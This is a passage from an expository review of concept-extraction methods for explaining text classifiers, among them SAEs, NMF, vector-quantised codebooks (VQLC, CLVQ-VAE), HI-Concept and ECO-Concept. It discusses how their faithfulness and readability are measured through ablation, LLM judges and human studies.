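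They suggest that PCA and SVD do badly because they pack as much information as possible into a few directions, so a reader has to interpret concepts that each stand for several things, often different ones at the positive and negative ends. NMF and SAEs spread the information over more concepts, with only some active in any one text. Sparsity cannot be the whole explanation, because ICA tied with the SAE even though its codes are generally all non-zero. With so few methods, which differ in several ways at once, the correlations can't show which property helps readers.

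### When the reader already knows the classes

An LLM can use general information about surgeons to classify a biography, without using any information about the classifier. To prevent this, Poché and colleagues also ran each kind of prompt with anonymised class names, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". The table shows the average change in score when they added concepts from NMF, the SAE or ICA to a prompt.

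| Prompt | Real class names | Anonymised class names |
|---|---|---|
| Global explanation, no examples | +1.7 points | +15.0 |
| Global explanation and examples | −0.3 | +5.8 |
| Global and local explanations and examples | −0.5 | +4.4 |

With real class names, Poché and colleagues found no clear difference between prompts with and without explanations, and concluded that GPT-4o-mini was relying on a shortcut instead of the concepts. With anonymised names, explanations clearly helped. Adding local explanations to the global ones did not help further with either kind of name. Most of the differences between extraction methods also appeared in the anonymised tests, so the ranking of methods depends heavily on whether anonymisation works as intended.

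To look for the shortcut more closely, the 2026 replication by Poché and colleagues gave readers only the task description and the real class names, with no examples or explanations. On several datasets, the readers still agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time. The classifier was right on half the texts, so even if the readers agreed with it on all of those, they must also have matched at least 0.2/0.5 = 40% of its mistakes. Since they had no information about the classifier, the same ambiguous texts probably confused both.

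On IMDB, by contrast, readers given only the class names chose the correct class more than 90% of the time but agreed with the classifier on only about half of the texts. Adding examples and explanations made little difference. The readers were judging the sentiment of the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's output.

The problem persisted with newer readers. Gemma-4-12B (Google, 2026) and Phi-4 (Microsoft) behaved much like Qwen. For all three, concepts typically raised the score by one to three points, while two other kinds of explanation, highlighted words and written reasons, helped less or not at all. For Llama-3.1-8B, an older model, every kind of explanation lowered the average score. Explicitly telling Qwen to reproduce another classifier's output, even when Qwen disagreed with it, generally made Qwen's predictions worse.

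Small gains could also mean that the concepts contained little useful information. The results by dataset suggest that the shortcut is the better explanation, since explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where readers had to separate similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. The classifier is unreliable on this dataset, and readers did worse there without explanations, so they had more to learn.

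### When an explanation gives away the class names

Anonymisation can fail because the explanation may reveal the class names. If the explanation lists a concept with the words "surgery" and "scalpel" as counting towards Class_0, the reader can infer that Class_0 means "surgeon" and go back to classifying the texts itself. This raises the score even if the explanation contains nothing about how the classifier behaves.

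Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately uninformative explanation that used the class names as the concepts, so the explanation for "surgeon" was "surgeon". With real class names, this changed the average score by only 0.2 points compared with no explanation. With anonymised names, it raised the score by 13.8 points and beat every extraction method. The best of those methods, the SAE, scored 2.2 points lower.

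Revealing the class names could also account for much of the gain from explanations in the original experiments. A reader who sees anonymised classes and no examples can only guess what each class means, so the 15-point gain in that case may come largely from learning the names. Examples make the names easier to work out, but this can still be hard with ten occupations, because the reader sees only about two biographies for each and the classifier has mislabelled around half of them.

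This also changes how to interpret a low rank. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, the first SVD concept for "dentist" had the words scholarship, Ph.D., professor and faculty, and counted against the class. The SAE's first concept had D.D.S., dentistry and teeth, and counted towards it. A reader would be able to identify an anonymised class immediately from the SAE's concept, but not from SVD's. But with real class names, readers scored an average of 71.2% at predicting the classifier with either method, even though the SAE's concepts were easier to read.

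Across all the datasets, the SAE still had an advantage when the class names were visible. It won 60% to 66% of its comparisons with each of the other methods, by an average of 1.3 to 1.8 points, and the differences were statistically significant. ICA also beat SVD. This is some evidence that the choice of extraction method matters for prediction, but the effect is much smaller than the anonymised tests suggest. The correlations with faithfulness combine both kinds of test, so they may partly show that faithful concepts are better at identifying classes. Recalculating them using only the tests with real class names would show how much of the relationship remains.

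### Methods, layers and readers still to test

The SAE in ConSim was an early design with a sparsity penalty, and Poché and colleagues think its results are probably an underestimate. The replication used the same basic type. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) makes newer designs easier to test by providing an open-source library with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The library uses ConSim to measure general usefulness and also includes measures of reconstruction, sparsity and stability.

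A low score can come from the model, the extraction or the label, and Poché and colleagues note that researchers lack ways to tell which. Researchers can use ConSim to narrow down the cause by keeping the concepts fixed and changing only their labels. If every kind of label gives a low score, the concepts themselves become the most likely cause, although all the labels could still be bad.

Both studies also took their concepts from just before the classifier's final step. If that step is linear, multiplying a concept's code by the gradient of a class score gives the concept's direct contribution to that score. Activations at this depth tend to be organised by class, which may be why so many concepts resemble class names. Concepts from earlier layers may be more varied and reveal fewer class names, but their effects on the output are harder to summarise in one number.

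Neither study used human readers. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM readers tended to reach the same conclusions as people, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that people would produce the same ranking. An LLM also has the whole prompt available while it predicts, whereas a person working from memory would probably forget most of the 15 word lists in the sample prompt.

People could take the same shortcut, since they also know what a dentist is. The replication's recommendations therefore apply to human studies too. They include testing mainly on texts that the classifier gets wrong, choosing tasks that readers cannot easily solve from prior knowledge, and comparing every method with an explanation that only names the class. If the dentist classifier relies on Indian names, a good test would include biographies of Indian physicians whom it misclassifies as dentists.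 Knowing what dentists do would not help a reader predict these errors, but understanding the concept might.

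## Learned codebooks scored on both standards

A codebook assigns each activation to one concept in a learned list. This is a kind of clustering, but a neural network learns the list from small batches of data. Two studies by overlapping teams have scored codebooks on both standards, using ablation for faithfulness and judges for readability. Yu and colleagues' method is VQLC (Vector Quantized Latent Concepts). Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) presented the other method, CLVQ-VAE, in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* and also tested it with human readers.

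### How training builds a codebook

Both methods adapt vector quantisation, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, used to compress images and speech. VQLC leaves the language model unchanged and trains on its activations in five steps:

1. **Encode.** A small network, the encoder, turns an activation a into a vector z.
2. **Assign.** The method computes the squared distance from z to each of the 400 vectors in the codebook, called codes, and picks the nearest one, e.
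3. **Rebuild.** A second small network, the decoder, turns e into an approximation â of the original activation.
4. **Update.** Each code moves slightly towards the average of the encoder outputs that belong to it.
5. **Revive.** If a code receives no activations for 100 training steps, the method moves it to an encoder output that lies far from its own code.

The encoder and decoder learn by minimising

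L = ‖a − â‖² + β‖z − e‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codes. Choosing the nearest code has no useful gradient, so training copies the gradient from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output.

The codes themselves learn from a moving average, a rule that both teams take from *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models using Discrete Latent Variables* (2018). For each code, the method keeps a running count n and a running sum s:

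n ← 0.99n + 0.01 × (number of new members)

s ← 0.99s + 0.01 × (sum of new members)

e = s / n

Suppose a code is at (1, 0), with count n = 10 and sum s = (10, 0), and a batch adds ten new members whose average is (0.9, 0.3). The count stays at 10, the sum becomes (9.99, 0.03), and the code moves to (0.999, 0.003), which is 1% of the way to the new average. With a fixed encoder, this would be K-means in small steps.

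The moving average does not help a code that starts in an empty region and never gains a member. *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* (2020) shows that it mostly rescales the learning rate, so it does not fix bad starting points. In the worst case, called codebook collapse, most codes go unused. VQLC therefore starts with codes that are far apart and revives unused ones. For RoBERTa on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, the average effect of removing a concept was 0.729 with revival and 0.714 without it.

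### One code or several active directions

A codebook, like any clustering, assigns each review a single concept, so it cannot describe a review as part food and part service, as an SAE can. The reader has only one concept to interpret and no weak activations to consider, but this severely limits how much information the code can hold. A choice among 400 codes carries at most log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 bits, while the activation it replaces may contain 2,048 numbers.

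In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) measured how much this limit hurts performance by replacing activations with the sum of the k nearest codes. They trained small models on number sequences that followed artificial rules. The original model followed the rules 96.8% of the time. With codebooks at both the attention and feed-forward parts, the model followed them 63.7% of the time with k = 1 and 95.8% with k = 128, although the codebooks used with k = 128 were also twice as large.

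Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the models to work with their codebooks. Performance was significantly worse when they kept a model fixed and trained only the codebooks to reconstruct its activations. VQLC and CLVQ-VAE both keep the model fixed, which is necessary for explaining an existing model. Neither study reports how well the model works when its activations are replaced with the reconstructed ones, so their faithfulness results come entirely from removing concepts.

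### Time and memory

Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with K-means and with LACOAT, which uses hierarchical clustering. They applied all three to Qwen2.5-3B's activations on film reviews.

| Method | Run time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| VQLC | About 9 minutes for 500,000 tokens | 2.5 GB for 500,000 tokens |
| K-means | About 7 minutes for 500,000 tokens | 17.5 GB for 500,000 tokens |
| LACOAT | About 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens | 229 GB for 200,000 tokens |

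LACOAT failed on larger samples. The memory figures are not quite comparable, because VQLC and K-means ran on a graphics processor and LACOAT used ordinary memory. VQLC's figure also leaves out some storage. The 500,000 activations take up about 4.1 GB at 4 bytes per number, so most of them must have been stored elsewhere while VQLC worked on one batch.

K-means can also run in batches. *Efficient Clustering with Quality Guardrails for LLM-based Recommender Systems at Industry Scale* (2026) lists a mini-batch version whose running time depends on the size of the batch instead of the whole dataset. Yu and colleagues did not test this version, so part of VQLC's memory advantage may come from batching rather than the codebook.

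### VQLC's ablation results and judge ranks

The main experiments used each of four models with each of three datasets, for 12 settings in total. The models were fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, and Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B with a prompt. The datasets were AG News, film reviews from the ERASER collection, and Jigsaw, a set of online comments that people had marked as toxic or harmless.

For the faithfulness test, Yu and colleagues took the last-layer activation that determines the prediction, removed the direction of its concept and measured how much the model's confidence changed. The change was largest for VQLC in seven of the 12 settings and for K-means in the other five. The average across all 12 was 0.339 for VQLC, 0.333 for LACOAT and 0.308 for K-means. VQLC's advantage over LACOAT is therefore mainly that it needs fewer computing resources.

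For the human standard, three LLM judges ranked the methods' concepts from 1 (best) to 3 on 50 texts per setting. They saw the text, the model's prediction and, for each concept, its most frequent words or some example sentences. VQLC had the best average rank in eight settings, LACOAT in three and K-means in one.

The instructions told the judges to prefer concepts that match the specific topic of the text and explain the prediction. This criterion is closer to plausibility than readability, because a clear concept about the wrong topic would rank low. The prompt also had a field for each method's name, which could have influenced the judges if Yu and colleagues filled in the real names.

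### Two datasets, two answers

With Llama, the two standards conflicted on AG News but broadly agreed on Jigsaw.

| Dataset | Method | Change in confidence | Predictions changed | Average judge rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | VQLC | 0.028 | 35.4% | 2.08 |
| | K-means | 0.010 | 35.0% | 1.19 |
| | LACOAT | 0.026 | 35.0% | 1.91 |
| Jigsaw | VQLC | 0.123 | 13.6% | 1.63 |
| | K-means | 0.050 | 3.6% | 2.80 |
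| | LACOAT | 0.080 | 5.8% | 1.58 |

On AG News, K-means had the smallest effect on confidence but by far the best rank. On Jigsaw, VQLC beat K-means on both standards. LACOAT's rank was slightly better than VQLC's, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Since the model and the methods were the same on both datasets, whether the two standards disagree about VQLC and K-means must depend on the data.

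The AG News conflict is also less certain than it looks from the ranks. Removing a concept changed about 35% of the predictions for every method, so K-means' concepts look less faithful only on the confidence measure. The judges also agreed with each other less on AG News, where Kendall's W was 0.300, than on Jigsaw, where it was 0.715. A W of 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. One possible explanation for the conflict is that K-means found concepts that matched the articles' topics but had little to do with Llama's choice between the four labels.

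VQLC beat K-means on both standards in five of the 12 settings, and each method won on one standard in the other seven. In those seven, the two methods' effects on confidence differed by at most 0.018. In four of the five settings where VQLC won on both standards, the effects differed by 0.027 to 0.245. The standards therefore mostly disagreed when the methods had similar effects under ablation, and small changes in training could reverse such results. For example, on AG News with Qwen, K-means had a larger effect than VQLC (0.203 against 0.195), but VQLC with randomly chosen starting codes reached 0.226.

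### CLVQ-VAE: predicting a higher layer from a lower one

A language model copies much of its information from one layer to the next, so a concept found at one layer may be something the model merely passes along. CLVQ-VAE tries to find concepts that matter for later computation. It assigns each activation from a lower layer to a code, and its decoder predicts the activations several layers higher. For BERT and RoBERTa, for example, it encodes activations from layer 8 and predicts those at layer 12.

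It differs from VQLC in two other ways. During training, it picks a code at random from the five nearest, favouring closer ones, so that more codes are used. Its decoder also receives the original lower-layer activations along with the codes, so good predictions of the higher layer don't show that the codes contain the necessary information.

Garg and colleagues measured faithfulness with a probe they trained to predict the correct label from the lower layer's representation of the whole text. For each text, they found the token that contributed most to the model's prediction, removed that token's concept from the representation and measured how much the probe's accuracy fell. The table shows the fall as a percentage of the original accuracy. "Single-layer codebook" refers to the same method trained to rebuild the layer it starts from.

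| Model | Dataset | Clustering | Single-layer codebook | Single-layer SAE | Cross-layer SAE | CLVQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | ERASER | 28.6% | 92.8% | 74.7% | 50.3% | **93.2%** |
| | Jigsaw | **38.3%** | 1.1% | −0.7% | −0.6% | 32.8% |
| | AG News | 46.7% | 86.1% | 81.8% | 54.9% | **86.4%** |
| BERT | ERASER | 6.0% | 7.6% | 10.6% | **43.5%** | 35.6% |
| | Jigsaw | 15.8% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 7.3% | **18.0%** |
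| | AG News | 10.5% | 10.0% | **64.4%** | 55.2% | 13.0% |
| Llama | ERASER | **14.1%** | 11.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.3% |
| | Jigsaw | 7.5% | **9.6%** | 0.3% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| | AG News | **4.7%** | 1.8% | 0.0% | −0.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen | ERASER | 22.8% | 29.6% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 30.0% |
| | Jigsaw | 23.6% | 28.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | **30.1%** |
| | AG News | 15.0% | **19.3%** | 0.3% | −0.2% | 15.1% |

CLVQ-VAE came first in five of the twelve settings, but never with Llama. Clustering came first in three, the single-layer codebook in two, and each of the two SAEs in one, both times with BERT. Predicting a higher layer helped a lot in two settings, BERT on ERASER and RoBERTa on Jigsaw. In the other ten, CLVQ-VAE and the single-layer codebook were less than eight points apart.

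### What the ablation test rewards

Some of these results are too extreme to come from simply erasing a concept. On ERASER, removing CLVQ-VAE's concepts from RoBERTa lowered the probe's accuracy from 87.8% to 5.9%. A probe with no information about sentiment would be right about half the time on two roughly equal classes, so the edit must have moved most texts across the probe's decision boundary. The probe was not trained on edited activations, and RoBERTa's own later layers may not make the same mistakes.

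Removing almost any code can also lower the probe's accuracy, because the codes resemble one another. For RoBERTa on AG News, where the codes' average cosine similarity was 0.906, removing a token's own code lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 9.9%. Removing other tokens' codes still lowered it to 28.6%, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 68.8%. The token's own code had a larger effect than other tokens' codes in eight of the nine settings that Garg and colleagues checked, all except Qwen on AG News. They mostly chose the other codes from those farthest from the token's own, which made this comparison easier to pass.

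The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage for similar reasons. A code or cluster centre is an average of whole vectors, so it includes whatever all the activations have in common, while an SAE direction is meant to capture only one part of an activation. For Llama and Qwen, the edited representation was also an average over every token in the text, which could dilute an SAE concept active on only one token.

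Yu and colleagues' comparison with SAEs depends heavily on how the SAE concept is removed. They took the most active concept for each text and either removed the average activation of all the tokens for which that concept was the most active, or set the concept itself to zero. On AG News with Qwen3.5-2B, the first edit changed the model's confidence by 0.338 and the second by 0.030. With Gemma 3 4B, the first changed it by 0.021 and the second by 0.197. VQLC's figures were 0.444 on Qwen and 0.180 on Gemma, so it beat both SAE edits on Qwen but only the first on Gemma.

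### What the LLM judges preferred

Four LLM judges rated how well each concept supported the model's prediction, on a scale of 1 (poor), 2 (fair) and 3 (good). CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, the single-layer codebook 1.82, the cross-layer SAE 1.80 and clustering 1.68. The best average was therefore slightly below "fair", and the judges agreed only weakly on AG News (W = 0.225). Garg and colleagues also report a 66.7% win rate for CLVQ-VAE, which means that it won that share of head-to-head comparisons between methods, not that judges ranked its concept first on two-thirds of the texts.

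CLVQ-VAE's two headline results, from the ablation test and the judges' ratings, describe different sets of concepts. The ablation test used codebooks that started from ordinary K-means centres, while the judges rated codebooks that started from spherical K-means, which groups vectors by direction and ignores their length.

Garg and colleagues compared the starting points on both standards and describe the result as a trade-off. Ordinary K-means gave the largest fall in accuracy in seven of 12 settings, but the judges preferred spherical K-means by a single win, 15 of 24 comparisons (62.5%) against 14 of 24 (58.3%). The clearest difference was between random starting codes and ordinary K-means, and both standards favored K-means. Random codes won only six of 24 comparisons and usually did worse than ordinary K-means in the ablation test.

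### Predicting the model's label from a word cloud

For the human test, Garg and colleagues chose 19 film reviews from ERASER, with roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each class. They made two word clouds for each review, one from CLVQ-VAE's concept for the most important token and one from the concept that clustering gave for it. Fourteen annotators saw the clouds without the review, the model's prediction or the correct answer. They guessed whether the model had predicted positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

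| | CLVQ-VAE | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the model | 78.2% | 54.1% |
| Average confidence | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.86 | 0.59 |

For each method, 14 annotators each made a guess for 19 reviews, giving 266 guesses. The guesses matched the model 208 times for CLVQ-VAE and 144 times for clustering. But they were far from independent. The annotators nearly always agreed about CLVQ-VAE's clouds, so its result is more like matching the model on 15 of 19 reviews, compared with about ten for clustering. A sample of 19 has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points, so the difference is promising but not conclusive.

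People compared CLVQ-VAE only with clustering, the method the LLM judges had rated lowest. So the test doesn't show whether people would do better with CLVQ-VAE than with an SAE or the simpler single-layer codebook.

The task was also easier than predicting the model on new texts because annotators saw an explanation of the same prediction they were guessing, which ConSim avoids. A cloud containing only the word "negative" would have scored perfectly whenever the model predicted negative. CLVQ-VAE's codes do tend to separate the classes. In RoBERTa, "entertainment" went to one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. Negative reviews supplied 91% of the first code's tokens and 3% of the second's.

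Some word clouds also suggested why the model had made a mistake. One review praised actors for their impressions of Marlon Brando and Sharon Stone, but the model classified it as negative. The word cloud included "fake", "parody", "imitation" and "ripped", which suggests that the model associates imitation with negative reviews. Someone could test this by checking whether the model makes the same mistake on other reviews that praise an impression.

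## Training concepts to be influential or comprehensible

The methods described so far extract concepts first and test them afterwards. Other methods put one of the standards into the training objective, so that training favors concepts that meet it. HI-Concept (2024) rewards concepts whose removal changes a classifier's prediction. ECO-Concept (2025) builds a new classifier around its concepts and rewards those that a language model can describe.

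### How HI-Concept rewards influence

In *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid concepts that merely occur alongside what the classifier uses. In their example, because negative film reviews often contain the phrase "hot mess", a method might explain a negative prediction with a "weather" concept, even though removing that concept would not change the prediction.

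HI-Concept extends ConceptSHAP and leaves the classifier unchanged. It learns ten directions and computes a text's code for each one by multiplying the direction with the activation a, setting small results to zero. A small network r, the decoder, turns the codes z back into an activation, and the rest of the classifier, g, makes a prediction from it. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

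- **Prediction loss:** the difference between the original prediction g(a) and the rebuilt one g(r(z)).
- **Activation loss:** the squared distance between a and r(z).
- **Regularisation:** a term that pulls each direction towards the activations most similar to it and pushes the directions apart.
- **Impact loss:** −Σ |g(r(z)) − g(r(z₋ᵢ))|, where z₋ᵢ is the set of codes with concept i set to zero. The minus sign means that larger changes in the prediction lower the loss.

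Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that accurate reconstruction conflicts with high impact. They wait until halfway through training to add the impact loss, then freeze the decoder and adjust only the directions. Giving the impact loss more weight usually makes removing a concept more disruptive but makes predictions from the reconstruction less accurate.

### What the Llama result measures

The best-known result comes from Zhao and colleagues, who measured how often the rebuilt prediction matches Llama-7B's own when sorting AG News articles, and how much this agreement changes after they remove one concept. The average change rose from 2.83 to 27.79 percentage points.

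| Dataset | Method | Agreement with Llama | Change after removing one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | PCA | 85.4% | 0.03 points |
| | ConceptSHAP | 17.0% | 2.83 |
| | HI-Concept | 81.5% | 27.79 |
| IMDB | PCA | 95.2% | 0.03 |
| | ConceptSHAP | 18.8% | 1.60 |
| | HI-Concept | 87.9% | 28.69 |

ConceptSHAP started with little agreement to lose on AG News. As a share of each method's starting agreement, the change was 17% for ConceptSHAP and 34% for HI-Concept, a doubling rather than a tenfold rise. BERT gives a cleaner comparison because both methods reproduced its AG News predictions well (93.5% for ConceptSHAP and 99.9% for HI-Concept). The change for BERT was 4.4 points with ConceptSHAP and 10.5 points with HI-Concept.

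### Can training create the impact it measures?

A concept can strongly affect the rebuilt prediction even if the classifier doesn't use it. Suppose a classifier computes one number x, which is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and predicts "positive" when x is above zero. A concept model could encode x as z₁ = x + 10 and z₂ = 10, and decode it as z₁ − z₂.

| Intervention | Positive review | Negative review | Predictions preserved |
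|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 − 10 = 1 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 100% |
| Remove the first concept | −10 | −10 | 50% |
| Remove the second concept | 11 | 9 | 50% |

Reconstruction is perfect and both concepts look influential. But the second has the same value in every review, so it can't account for any difference in how the classifier treats them. It has an effect because the decoder must use it to cancel part of the first.

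Zhao and colleagues offer several safeguards, including the activation loss, which is intended to keep edited activations meaningful. However, it only constrains the activation rebuilt from all the concepts, not the one left after a removal. Their results for BERT on AG News also show that impact alone is a poor guide. Dropping the prediction loss raised the average change from 10.5 to 17.4 points but lowered agreement from 99.9% to 68.0%, and they say that such explanations cannot be trusted.

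They also ran an insertion test, which starts with the most important concept and adds the others one at a time. If every concept matters, agreement should rise gradually, and they report that only HI-Concept achieved this consistently. For T5, however, HI-Concept's plotted agreement jumped from 0% with up to five concepts to 50% with six and 99% with seven. Since 0% is worse than guessing among four topics, the partly rebuilt activations probably made T5 produce words that named none of them. PCA recovered 97% of T5's predictions with a single concept. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a weakness of PCA, but needing seven concepts instead of one does not by itself show that a method is faithful.

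A test on artificial images came closer to answering the objection. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape. Only five kinds determined the labels, but the others were correlated with them. HI-Concept's advantage over ConceptSHAP grew from 3.3 to 6.2 points as the correlations became stronger. The results include effect sizes and a few example pictures, but not how many concepts matched the five shapes.

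### Did HI-Concept help people?

Four PhD students in AI-related fields predicted a classifier's output for AG News articles, first without help and later with highlighted words and topic keywords.

| Help | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) | Seconds per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 3.2 | 10.7 |
| ConceptSHAP | 68.5% | 2.7 | 10.6 |
| Polyjuice (edited versions of the text) | 73.5% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
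| HI-Concept | 80.5% | 3.5 | 9.3 |

The percentages are consistent with 200 answers per condition, which would mean the students gave 16 more correct answers with HI-Concept than without help. The order of the conditions may have contributed, because the students saw the same articles first without help, then with ConceptSHAP and last with HI-Concept. Practice can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy fell with ConceptSHAP. The keywords may also have revealed the predicted topic, as in other tests that show the explanation during prediction.

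This study replaced a weaker one in the preprint, *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023). In the earlier study, four annotators picked the words they thought caused each prediction. HI-Concept gave those words an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. That test measured plausibility, because the annotators could only guess which words the classifier had used.

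### A later test found less coherent concepts

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, compared HI-Concept with other methods on seven language models and four datasets, using 20 concepts each. They also introduced ClassifSAE, a TopK sparse autoencoder with two additions: a linear classifier that has to reproduce the language model's predicted label from a subset of the concepts, and a penalty that discourages any concept from being active on more than 10% of texts. The language model stays unchanged.

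Influence is how often removing a concept changes the prediction, counted only on texts where the concept is active. If a concept is active on 5% of texts and removing it changes 40% of those predictions, it scores 40%, whereas an average over all texts would give 2%. Coherence is how similar the texts that activate a concept are to one another, relative to typical pairs from the same dataset, as computed by a separate model. The table shows three of the seven models.

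| Model | Method | Predictions changed | Coherence | Texts on which a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 0.25 | 38% |
| | HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39% |
| | ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 10% |
| GPT-J | ConceptSHAP | 2.9% | 0.26 | 32% |
| | HI-Concept | 26.2% | 0.06 | 59% |
| | ClassifSAE | 12.0% | 0.47 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ConceptSHAP | 2.4% | 0.39 | 25% |
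| | HI-Concept | 7.3% | 0.10 | 61% |
| | ClassifSAE | 17.6% | 0.37 | 10% |

HI-Concept had the largest effect on six of the seven models but was less coherent than ConceptSHAP on all seven. Le Bail and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between causality and interpretability. The trade-off seems avoidable, because ClassifSAE had a larger effect than ConceptSHAP on every model and was more coherent on six.

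Part of the difference in coherence probably comes from how often the concepts are active. A concept active on 60% of AG News articles has to cover at least three of the four equally common topics, so its texts will vary. HI-Concept's impact loss adds up changes over all the training texts, which may favour such broad concepts. The coherence score doesn't involve human readers, so it can't show whether people find ClassifSAE's concepts easier to understand.

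*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, an interactive tool that uses sparse autoencoders to examine classifiers. The tool's pilot evaluation included a standard usability questionnaire.

### How ECO-Concept builds in its concepts

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, argue that explaining a finished model cannot guarantee that the model uses the concepts, because it never encountered them in training. ECO-Concept is therefore a new classifier whose predictions have to go through 20 learned concepts:

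1. RoBERTa computes an activation for each token.
2. The concepts compete for each token, which divides its attention among a few of them. This mechanism, slot attention, comes from research on recognising objects in images.
3. The classifier adds up each concept's attention over the whole text.
4. A linear layer turns the 20 totals into class scores.

Suppose a beer review has a total of 2.4 for "clear golden colour" and 0.5 for "sour taste", and the concepts' weights for the positive class are 0.5 and −1. They then contribute 1.2 and −0.5 to that class's score. Further training terms make each concept consistent across texts and different from the others.

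After this first stage, language models provide feedback. GPT-4o reads the ten texts that most activate a concept and either summarises the concept in at most ten words or reports that it found no relation. GPT-4o-mini reads the summary and marks the matching tokens in up to 100 other texts. The loss is the squared difference between these marks and the concept's attention, with more weight on important concepts. If the attention on three tokens is (0, 0.8, 0.3) and the marks are (0, 1, 0), the squared difference is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. For a concept without a clear meaning, the target is zero everywhere, which pushes the classifier to stop using that concept.

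This step finds words that fit a concept, as ordinary labelling does, but it also changes the concept to fit the words. The process repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took no more than three rounds. Once trained, the classifier runs without the language models.

Sun and colleagues found that ECO-Concept was as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on four of seven datasets and 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate on the other three. The feedback stage either left accuracy unchanged or lowered it slightly.

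The gain from feedback was also modest. The average share of concepts with a clear meaning appears to have risen from about 62% to 68%. COCKATIEL's average was 50%, so most of ECO-Concept's advantage over it seems to predate the feedback. About a third of the final concepts still had no clear meaning, although they could affect predictions.

### The human comparison

Sun and colleagues recruited readers through Prolific, an online survey platform. In an intruder test with 42 participants, each question showed four highlighted examples, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets.

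| Method | Intruder found |
|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | 80.7% |
| COCKATIEL | 72.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 58.8% |
| ProtoTEx (a classifier built on learned prototypes) | 57.1% |

ECO-Concept came first on every dataset, though on two of them it beat COCKATIEL by only one answer out of 60. Its consistent lead is still reasonable evidence that its concepts are easier to recognise.

The evidence for usefulness is weaker. Another 24 participants tried to predict the classifiers' outputs on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, first without explanations and then with one method's explanation.

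| Explanation | Beer reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

With three answers per text, ECO-Concept beat COCKATIEL by one answer out of 60 on beer reviews and two on news. The explanations also showed how much each concept contributed to each class. For ECO-Concept, these contributions sum to the class scores, so a reader could find the prediction by adding them up and comparing the totals, without understanding any concept.

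### Faithful to which model?

When a model is built so that its predictions go through the concepts, each concept's contribution to the class scores can be calculated exactly, but the concept's label may still be inaccurate. RoBERTa's activation for "golden" also contains information from the rest of the review, so the attention it receives could depend on whether the reviewer liked the beer. The classifier's only input is the total attention for each concept. If "colour" helps it predict ratings, the total probably differs between praise and criticism, and a label that mentions only colour would omit that difference.

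The guarantee also applies only to the new classifier. Suppose a news site already uses a RoBERTa model and wants to know why it misfiled an article. ECO-Concept and the ordinary RoBERTa classifier were both right on 94.1% of AG News, but equally accurate models can make different mistakes or reach the same answer for different reasons. ECO-Concept's explanation might therefore be wrong about the model that misfiled the article. NMF can raise a similar problem when the classifier needs an added layer and further training.

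HI-Concept does not change the existing model, but its explanations come from an approximation of it. On AG News, the prediction rebuilt from its concepts differed from Llama's for nearly one article in five, so for those articles the concepts explain a prediction that Llama did not make.

| | HI-Concept | ECO-Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | Concepts whose removal changes the prediction | Accurate classification and concepts that match their descriptions |
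| Main thing left unchecked | Whether the decoder creates the effect | Whether the labels cover everything the concepts contribute |
| Existing model | Unchanged | Replaced |

A model might not use concepts it never encountered in training, which is a reason to test those concepts but does not rule out explaining a finished model. A classifier can rely on a pattern that nobody has named, and ablation can provide evidence that it does. ECO-Concept's equal accuracy is a good reason for someone who is free to choose a new classifier to consider one with built-in concepts, but an auditor investigating a past decision has to explain the model that made it.

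## Choosing concepts for a particular user and task

How readable and faithful a set of concepts needs to be depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be for the person using it. The table compares four jobs.

| Job | Costlier failure | Tests to require |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tracing errors | Unreadable concept during the search, unfaithful one during the repair | Reading strong and weak examples, then editing texts or ablating the concept before changing the model |
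| Auditor checking for a forbidden cue | Unfaithful concept | Preservation of the model's outputs, ablation against other directions, edited texts |
| Analyst exploring a corpus | Unreadable concept | Agreement between readers, and a check that the pattern holds in new texts |
| Person asking why a decision went against them | Unfaithful concept | A rerun of that person's own case, then a check that lay readers understand the explanation |

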